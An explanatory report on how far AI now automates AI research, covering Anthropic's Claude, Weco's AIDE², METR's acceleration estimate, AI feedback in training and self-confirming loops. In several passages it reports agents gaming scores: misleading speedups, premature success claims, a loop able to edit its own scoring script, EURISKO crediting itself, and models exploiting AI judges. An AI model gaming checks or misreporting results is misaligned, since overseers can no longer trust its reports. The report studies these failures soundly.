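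A Claude judge might also favour Claude. The second set of moments is a partial check, since a strongly biased judge would have preferred the models' suggestions there too. With only 129 moments in the sample, the 64 percent could be off by about eight points in either direction. Still, it rose from 51 percent in about five months on those same moments, which is some evidence that models are getting better at this part of research taste.

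The evidence on research ideas is also mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reviewers judged ideas from language models more novel than ideas from human experts. In a follow-up, the advantage shrank once researchers carried out the ideas. An idea that sounds new is easier to produce than one that works, and a laboratory with limited compute has to tell them apart before running experiments. Agents also have trouble later in the process. In the summer 2026 experiment that Salvaggio describes, they were bad at dropping an approach that had plainly failed.

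### Choosing the problem

Anthropic describes how its staff take on more responsibility as they gain experience. A new employee might fix an export button that someone reported as broken. A more experienced one investigates why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

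None of the experiments above tested that judgment. In the speed test and the safety project, people had chosen the problem before Claude started, and in the next-step comparison a researcher was already investigating something. A good test would be hard to design, because a laboratory may need a year to learn whether a problem was worth the effort, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had worked on something else. The evidence that people are better at choosing problems is therefore mostly the opinion of those who do it. They may well be right, but nobody has measured the size of their advantage.

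Anthropic offers two arguments that this advantage will not slow progress much. The first is that most advances in AI don't need a brilliant choice of problem. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In the meantime, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. The second is that if Claude did nearly everything else, people could spend their time setting directions, and each would direct far more work than before.

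This is plausible for the next few models. But someone still has to decide which of the many things that break deserve attention, and Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. When there are more ideas than the available compute can test, choosing among them becomes more valuable, at least until AI can choose as well as people can.

The second argument is that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. Language models, for example, once failed to explain why jokes are funny and later learned to do it. Anthropic treats the next-step results as an early sign that research taste will follow the same pattern. The comparison is somewhat weak, though, because the internet has many jokes and explanations of them, and a reader can tell at once whether an explanation is right. There are far fewer records of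 how good researchers choose their problems, and it can take years to learn whether they chose well. A company might collect such data over time by recording its researchers' decisions and the results. Anthropic's 256 moments are a small collection of this kind, although Anthropic used them for testing and they cover next steps, not whole research programmes.

### Judging the result

AI has already taken over part of the judging. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of these bugs, so the automated reviewer adds to human review.

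Claude also judges other Claude models in two of the measurements above, the success rate of coding sessions and the comparison of next steps. This lets Anthropic score many more cases than its staff could read, but a mistake that both models tend to make would count as a success. People who check a sample of the verdicts can catch some of these errors, but only if they understand the work well enough to disagree with Claude.

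Work is harder to understand when somebody else has done it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If many researchers reach this point, they will still approve results, but their approval will be a less reliable check.

The agents' own reports can't replace human checking. Srikanth and colleagues report that, in studies of automated research, agents often drift from the experiment they set out to do or announce success too early. People also judge whether the score still measures what they care about, a judgment that no score includes. Anthropic's researchers did this when they warned that a 52-fold speedup would not carry over to real training.

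### An agent that rewrote itself for eight days

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tested what happens when people make all their decisions in advance and then leave. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent's "harness" but doesn't change the language model itself. The harness is the code around the model that determines what input the model gets, which earlier attempt it builds on and how it uses its budget.

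In the inner loop of AIDE², a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target or solving puzzles from programming contests. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and grades, then proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks with the same budget and keeps it if its average score on hidden data is better than the best so far.

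| Part of the experiment | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks and the scoring | People, in advance |
| Choosing the language models and budgets | People, in advance |
| Setting the rule for accepting a rewrite | People, in advance |
| Proposing rewrites | An agent that people had designed |
| Testing each rewrite and applying the rule | Software |
| Checking the gains on other benchmarks | People, afterwards |

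In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The system accepted two and four rewrites in two further runs, so the first result was not just luck, though it was the best of the three.

Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far, so it could use its whole budget refining one mediocre idea. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. Other changes did nothing, including a rule meant to stop the agent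 from picking a result that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed the agent's choice.

The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites, where the final agent matched or beat the production agent. One of these was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks.

The final agent also cheated less than the original. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs that run on AI chips, then tested whether the gains held up in real training code. They didn't in 55 percent of cases for the original agent, 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the production agent. This improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but misleading results were still common, and the researchers knew this only because they had designed a separate test.

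In one case, the loop fixed a bug in its own evaluation. The scoring script for one task marked every test case as failed if any single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch for this. The fix was good, but an agent that can change its scoring script could also make the scoring more lenient.

The experiment was recursive only in a limited sense. Weco's production agent proposed the rewrites throughout the eight days. The system kept improving the inner agent but never used it to look for the next improvement, so in terms of Yudkowsky's bond analogy, the gains accumulated without raising the interest rate.

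Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps propose the rewrites, then compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each agent led three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs started from the same inner agent. The runs led by the improved agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the production agent with 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out chance.

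So AIDE² made an agent better at research tasks but didn't show that it had become better at improving agents. Such improvement may still be possible. The improved agent did about as well as one that took people two years to develop, and all six runs may have been close to the limit of what a better harness can do for a fixed language model. Automating the engineering made compute the scarcer resource, even for checking whether the automation had worked. Another test would have to be much larger, and Srikanth and colleagues say that the cost was prohibitive.

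### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the overall share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company put this share at 26 percent and said it would update such measures regularly to show outsiders how quickly AI is building the next generation of models. *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), adds that the figure is for August and that more than 90 percent of the tasks reached at least the level of "AI collaboration". If leading is the higher level, as the wording suggests, Claude took part in about two-thirds of the work without leading it.

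Claude can write more than 80 percent of the code and lead only about a quarter of the work because the first figure counts lines and the second depends on who is in charge. Neither measures the value of the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still have little to do with the few decisions that matter most to the next model. Anthropic also does the classifying, so the change over time may be more informative than any single figure, provided that the company doesn't change its definitions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones, which seems unlikely if people are handing over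 the easiest work first.

OpenAI has described its progress in terms of jobs. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and said the company might fail. An intern usually works on a problem somebody else has chosen, and somebody else judges the result. The 2026 goal therefore covers roughly the steps at which AI was already strongest, and the 2028 goal includes the rest. A job title is easy to understand but hard to check, because interns vary so much that OpenAI could reasonably use the label for systems with quite different abilities. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, since a company might have a very capable automated intern and use it for only a small part of its research.

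### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

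METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

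The result depends quite heavily on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure.

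Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with about the same rate of progress before and after. With unreleased internal models included, the jump looks more like a lasting change in pace. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

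A faster pace does not by itself mean that AI is the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks that other factors helped in late 2025. Its guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, then AI supplies about 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution would be only about 0.3. (Even a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done, perhaps tenfold according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.)

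Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly training methods are improving and details of what might slow research down. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen this evidence, were very uncertain how to interpret it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

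In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording matters especially because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in its public statement because its most concrete tests of AI's research ability had begun to saturate.

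METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. So the acceleration METR measured happened while people were still involved in those parts. The public version of its assessment doesn't break down the speedup by stage of training, and outsiders can't tell whether it came mostly from faster coding, more experiments or better choices about which experiments to run.

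## Human examples and human judgment in AI training

Researchers at AI companies are a small minority of the people whose work goes into a model. Many millions of others wrote the text it learned from, mostly without knowing it would be used that way, and tens of thousands have written or graded answers for pay. These contributors are part of the loop too.

A company usually trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, so the people who wrote that text contribute to nearly everything the model can do. Next, the model learns to imitate example answers, which people originally wrote for this purpose. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which every attempt needs a score. People can provide the scores, typically by choosing the better of two answers. Because this is slow, companies often train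 a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. People can also write a test or a set of rules and let software do the scoring.

Machines now do part of all four jobs.

| What people supply | What does part of it now | What still comes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining | Text that models generate | The original writing that generated text draws on |
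| Example answers | A model's own best answers | Examples for tasks that no program can check |
| Judgments of outputs | Automatic checks and models that act as judges | Judgments in fields without a reliable check |
| Tests and rules | Models that pose problems and draft scoring criteria | The decision about what a test should measure |

### From human games to automatic marking

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a world champion at the board game Go, learned partly from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. It played against itself and learned from the result of each game. After three days, it beat an earlier champion version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, and after 40 days it was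 stronger than every previous version.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it still depended on a goal that people had set. The rules of Go determine who has won, so nobody had to judge its moves. Most work has no such rule. For example, a model could practise by writing a million condolence letters, with no rule to determine which ones were good.

For language models, AI companies first tried to replace the human judge with another model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes how to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles. A model used these to criticise and revise its own answers, then picked the answer in each pair that fit the principles better. These choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness in reinforcement learning, although people still judged which answers were helpful.

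One stated reason for the method is that a company can change its objective by editing the principles, without collecting new labels. A few people can then do by writing principles what used to take thousands of separate judgments. Human labour therefore fell much more than human influence, which moved to the people who wrote the principles. By October 2023, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) had listed 39 cases in which AI helped to improve AI, including some in which AI feedback had replaced human feedback.

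A model can also grade its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each one out of five. The next version learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model won 9.9 percent of the comparisons after the first round, 15.4 percent after the second and 20.4 percent after the third.

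The model also became better at grading, which was the method's main appeal. A reward model that learns from people and then stays fixed can limit the model it trains, so Yuan and colleagues wanted the two to improve together. But the method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that it mostly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. Yuan and colleagues also expected the gains to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four rounds of the same method on a smaller model, with a control on answer length. The win rate rose from 22.9 percent to 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and then 35.5, so the fourth round added only 0.6 points.

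### DeepSeek's two models

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek returned to rewards based on fixed rules, similar to those that decide a game of Go. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it when its final answer was correct and in the required format. A program checked the answers. This training, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, included no human examples of how to reason.

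For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training then strengthened each answer according to how its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the correct four. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because there is no correct answer to strengthen.

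The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. When the researchers took the most common of several answers, it reached 86.7 percent, far above the average human competitor's score. Guo and colleagues argue that human examples may even hinder training, because people who write out a solution often omit where they checked their work or changed their minds.

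The result still depended heavily on human writing. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues think the mathematics and code in this material let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added generated text on purpose.

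R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples that were easier to read. It later selected the model's own best answers and, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), combined them with other data into about 800,000 training examples. For general helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, after another DeepSeek model had chosen the better answer in each pair.

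DeepSeek added this reward only at the end of training. Over that last stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, the same kind of GPT-judged comparison that Yuan and colleagues used, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The AlpacaEval gain may somewhat overstate the model's improvement, since the model had just been trained to score well with one AI judge and was then evaluated by another. DeepSeek used the reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on it led the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Where DeepSeek had no reliable signal, it went back to human annotators.

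People also had to choose questions that the model could solve some of the time. AI can now do much of this too. Chen and colleagues describe two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that start with a pretrained model and no human-written tasks. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" earns rewards for posing problems at the edge of what a "Solver" can do, and the two improve together. This works very well when a program can check the answers, though people still decide what the program checks.

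### What experts are still paid to supply

AI companies had few automatic checks for work outside mathematics and code, so they paid people to write more. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the industry has spent billions of dollars on professionals who write strict, detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

One of these workers, whom the article calls Katya, had gone into content marketing for a stable career, but AI had automated much of it. Mercor, a company that sells training data, hired her after an AI interviewed her. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training or why. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning.

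The list of criteria, or rubric, is probably the most valuable part of this work, because an expert writes it once and a company can reuse it as often as it likes. A lawyer who grades one memo produces one score. If the lawyer instead writes a rubric that gives a memo two points for naming the right statute and one for stating the filing deadline, and subtracts three for citing a case that doesn't exist, a model can use it to grade thousands of memos.

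Mercor says it pays experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, according to Fortune (2026). That would buy about 23,000 hours of work a day. Mercor also says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so the average would be between five and six hours a week per person. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor's recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers, and that the company places people with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a wider workforce that includes laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings.

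People still have plenty left to do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts the occupations with at least one task that public AI benchmarks test with five or more questions, and finds 208 out of 923. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells the data that would fill them. The count also leaves out private tests, including those that AI companies have already paid for.

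AI is beginning to do this work as well. Chen and colleagues cite research in which rubrics that models write for themselves come closer to those of experts. AI has had less success with a related job, writing the "skills" that AI agents often work from. These are written procedures for a type of task, sometimes with code attached. On a 2026 benchmark, skills written by people raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain. Several groups are already trying to close that gap.

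### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can stand in for human judgment by how far one can trust them.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | It applies only to work that someone has stated formally |
| Execution feedback | Running a program against tests | A faulty program can pass incomplete tests |
| Learned judge | A reward model, or a language model that grades answers | It is only as good as its own understanding, and a model can learn to exploit it |
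| The model's opinion of itself | Its confidence, or how often its answers agree | It is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game |

Evaluators lower in the table are less reliable but cover more kinds of work. A proof checker can't grade a poem, but a language model can be asked to grade anything. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof is valid, not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

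Chen and colleagues find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement in the papers they survey follows this ranking. Systems that write and test programs have found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, but those that criticise their own reasoning without outside information often fail to improve it and sometimes make it worse. Chen and colleagues describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. The pattern could partly be an effect of measurement, since a good checker makes improvement both easier to achieve and easier to prove. For example, a model might have become much better at giving advice without anyone being able to show it.

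A sound checker doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. Chen and colleagues cite Lin's coding experiments, in which a model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the test results were correct throughout.

Still, the ranking explains fairly well why mathematics and code moved first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person would have needed about 89,000 hours to mark them all, which is more than 40 years of full-time work. A computer can run a test or compare a number with the correct answer in far less time, and fatigue and confident prose don't affect its marking. Mathematics and programming also came with large collections of problems that already had answers or tests. In medicine, by contrast, it can take years to learn whether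 a treatment plan was good, and doctors can't try 16 plans on one patient to compare them.

Human judgment covers more than any program can, which is why AI companies pay for it. But human graders, like learned judges, have limited understanding, and fluent answers can mislead them. Chen and colleagues note that language models agree with human judges about 80 percent of the time, although the models tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. A model may therefore be a good enough substitute for a human when judging ordinary chat. The case for a human judge is strongest when the work is new or when the model's errors are unlike a person's.

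### When nothing enters from outside

Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 16 times, answering 418 in 12 attempts and 408, the correct answer, in the other four. If a calculator evaluates the answers, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73, as in the DeepSeek example. If the loop instead rewards the most common answer, each correct one gets −1.73, and training makes the model more confident of 418. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. It requires only a judge that shares the model's mistakes, not dishonesty or clever exploitation. Chen and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards based on a model's own confidence favour the mistakes it is most sure of.

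A milder version occurs without any training. The Mirror Loop tested models from three companies by having them criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, as the models increasingly just reworded what they had. Adding a single step of outside verification in the third round made the revisions more informative again.

Models can also lose variety when they train on one another's output. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the output gradually degenerated. By the ninth model, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

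A simple calculation shows why rare things go first. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a particular plant, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 sentences for its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the plant is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Neither the successor nor any later model would then be trained on text about the plant. A larger sample delays the loss, but a topic that has vanished can't come back unless someone adds text about it from outside.

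Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round. In another paper from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that it matters a great deal whether new data replace the old. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time adds the same error in every round, so after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times as large as after one. If each round's output joins everything that came before, the total can't exceed

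$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first round. They found the same pattern in language models, which got steadily worse when generated text replaced the original but not when it accumulated alongside it.

AI companies are therefore unlikely to ruin their models just by using generated data. They keep human text and filter what models produce, as DeepSeek did when it selected the best answers. A filter that checks answers brings in outside information even if a model wrote all the text that passes. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade but that nobody has to run one in practice. No one yet knows how little outside information is enough to prevent this degradation.

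Keeping the original data doesn't prevent every loss of variety. A model that writes problems for another model to solve may settle on a narrow range that reliably earns rewards, leaving the other model with nothing new to learn. Conversations between models also tend to drift towards the same few themes, whatever the starting topic.

Self-improving systems can also game their scores, a problem older than language models. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb. The program rated each rule by its contribution to discoveries. One rule reached nearly the top rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. The explainer also gives a modern example, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which added a step in which the model judges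 its own verdicts. In that step, the model's judgments gradually drifted towards high scores.

A second AI judge doesn't solve the problem if it can drift along with the first. Several groups now train evaluators together with the models they evaluate because they reasonably think a fixed judge can't keep up with an improving model. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this escapes the self-confirming loop or only adds another layer to it.

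### Judging results and choosing goals

For some tasks, people have nearly left the judging step altogether. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training, which spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model after pretraining. It proposed changes to the data and training method, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human help. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and came eighth among roughly 4,000.

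Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its leaderboard score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat very high internal scores as suspect. This is an impressive correction that people often fail to make, but the system could make it only because the leaderboard provided an outside score that it couldn't alter. People had also chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

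Automatic judges do much worse when they have to judge research. SoundnessBench, another project in the survey, gave twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to an AI conference. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of the work, and the models were consistently too optimistic. In a separate test of AI agents doing research, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission when an automatic reviewer saw only the text. Reviews that also covered the code and data showed that this assessment was too generous. An evaluator that reads only the final report can give a high score to a convincing account of work that went badly.

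These failures may well shrink, because there is an answer to whether a proposal is sound, and companies can collect examples of good and bad ones. It is harder to say what would count as evidence that a goal is worth pursuing. For example, the laboratory that wants its coding model to complete more long tasks might have valid and varied tests, and its scores might rise for years after customers have stopped needing that kind of program. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and point out that, unlike the other failures, it leaves no trace in the numbers a loop already tracks.

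An AI could propose new goals, and it may become better than people at predicting which research directions will succeed, though Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment there. Somebody can eventually check whether a research direction succeeded, but whether people are glad of the result is a fact about those people. Even if a model predicted their answer more accurately than any committee of experts, the prediction would still be right or wrong depending on what they actually want. Human judgment therefore keeps a role however good AI becomes, as long as the system's purpose is to serve people. That role could be small, however, because a company might rely on a few surveys and user complaints instead of employing graders.

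## How far the remaining human steps limit the pace

People may end up doing only a small part of AI development, but that part can still limit the overall pace. If someone has to spend an hour reviewing each change to a model's training code, no change can take less than an hour, however quickly AI writes and tests it. A company can accept that delay, try to shorten it, or have AI do the review.

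### An hour of review

Suppose a change to the training code takes ten hours, nine to write and test it and one for a colleague to review it. If AI does the writing and testing 50 times as fast, the nine hours shrink to about eleven minutes, but the review still takes an hour. The whole job then takes about an hour and eleven minutes, which is only about 8.5 times as fast as before.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share $h$ of the original time goes to steps that don't speed up, and everything else goes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

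$$\frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{s}}.$$

With $h = 0.1$ and $s = 50$, the speed-up is $1/0.118$, or about 8.5. While the review takes an hour, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, which it would reach only if AI did its part instantly.

Once review takes up most of the time, faster AI hardly helps. If AI worked 100 times as fast instead of 50, the overall speed-up would rise only from 8.5 to 9.2. If the reviewer finished in half an hour, the speed-up would rise to almost 15. But reviews may get slower, because code that nobody on the team wrote is harder to check. If each review took an hour and a half, the speed-up would fall to about 6.

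Human review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers began to merge far more code, which the company explains by citing Amdahl's law. Anthropic doesn't say how much time its staff spend on review, so outsiders can't apply the formula using the company's own numbers. The company has seen the same shift in computer security, where Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and the slow part of the work is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

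Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the reviewer checks one change while AI writes the next, the team completes a change every hour, which is the full tenfold speed-up. Several reviewers could complete more changes per hour, but each change would still have to wait for its own review. This wait matters in research because the next experiment often depends on the result of the last one.

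The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a laboratory might run a hundred small experiments that nobody needs to review instead of one large experiment that somebody must review. The gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace another.

### When AI work can replace human work

Economists describe this with formulas that combine several inputs into one output. In the simplest case, AI can do everything a human researcher does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total amount of research labour as

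$$L = H + \frac{AK}{c}.$$

A company with $H$ human researchers can also run $AK/c$ AI workers, where $K$ is the computing power available to run them, $A$ is how efficiently they run, and $c$ is the computing power one AI worker needs when $A$ is 1. Suppose the company has 100 researchers and can run 900 equally good AI workers. If efficiency doubles, it can run 1,800. Each person still adds as much as before, but people now make up about 5 percent of the workforce instead of 10 percent. An AI worker also costs half as much to run, so the company has less reason to pay a person the old wage for the same work.

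At the other extreme, every piece of machine work $M$ requires a matching piece of human work $P$:

$$Y = \min(M, P).$$

This is the earlier case, in which a person can check only one of a machine's 1,024 proposed changes. Only more human work raises output in that case, so human work becomes more valuable as AI improves. Amdahl's law follows from this formula when people divide their time optimally between the two kinds of work.

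Many models use a formula between these extremes, called Cobb-Douglas. If machine work and human work matter equally, it is

$$Y = M^{1/2}P^{1/2}.$$

Eight times as much machine work then gives about 2.8 times the output. An extra hour of human work also adds about 2.8 times as much as before, although people's share of the total value stays at half. Human work becomes more valuable here too, but only as long as AI can't do it.

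The three cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and infinite when either input can fully replace the other. If AI work becomes plentiful and human work doesn't, people's share of the total value grows when the elasticity is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1.

Kwa used the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to estimate how easily coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's job. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of code needs a matching amount of thinking, writing and discussion. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, which rules out a strict bottleneck of this kind. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 is also hard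 to believe, because it would mean that AI has made coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

This argument works only if the additional code is worth having. Kwa says colleagues at METR now produce tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may also write longer code, and a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment is that it uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If so, the rise in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4-fold, and researchers get only about twice as much done. People also enjoy coding with AI, so they may do more of it than the research requires. Kwa's result is good evidence that the human part of the job hasn't held output at its old level, but it doesn't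 show how much further output can rise.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and it is even less clear how well labour can replace it. More thought might lead to better experiments, or to small ones that answer the same question as a large one. But somebody eventually has to test an idea on a model of realistic size.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But the companies' models were also growing, so an experiment close to full size needed more compute each year. When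 Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero.

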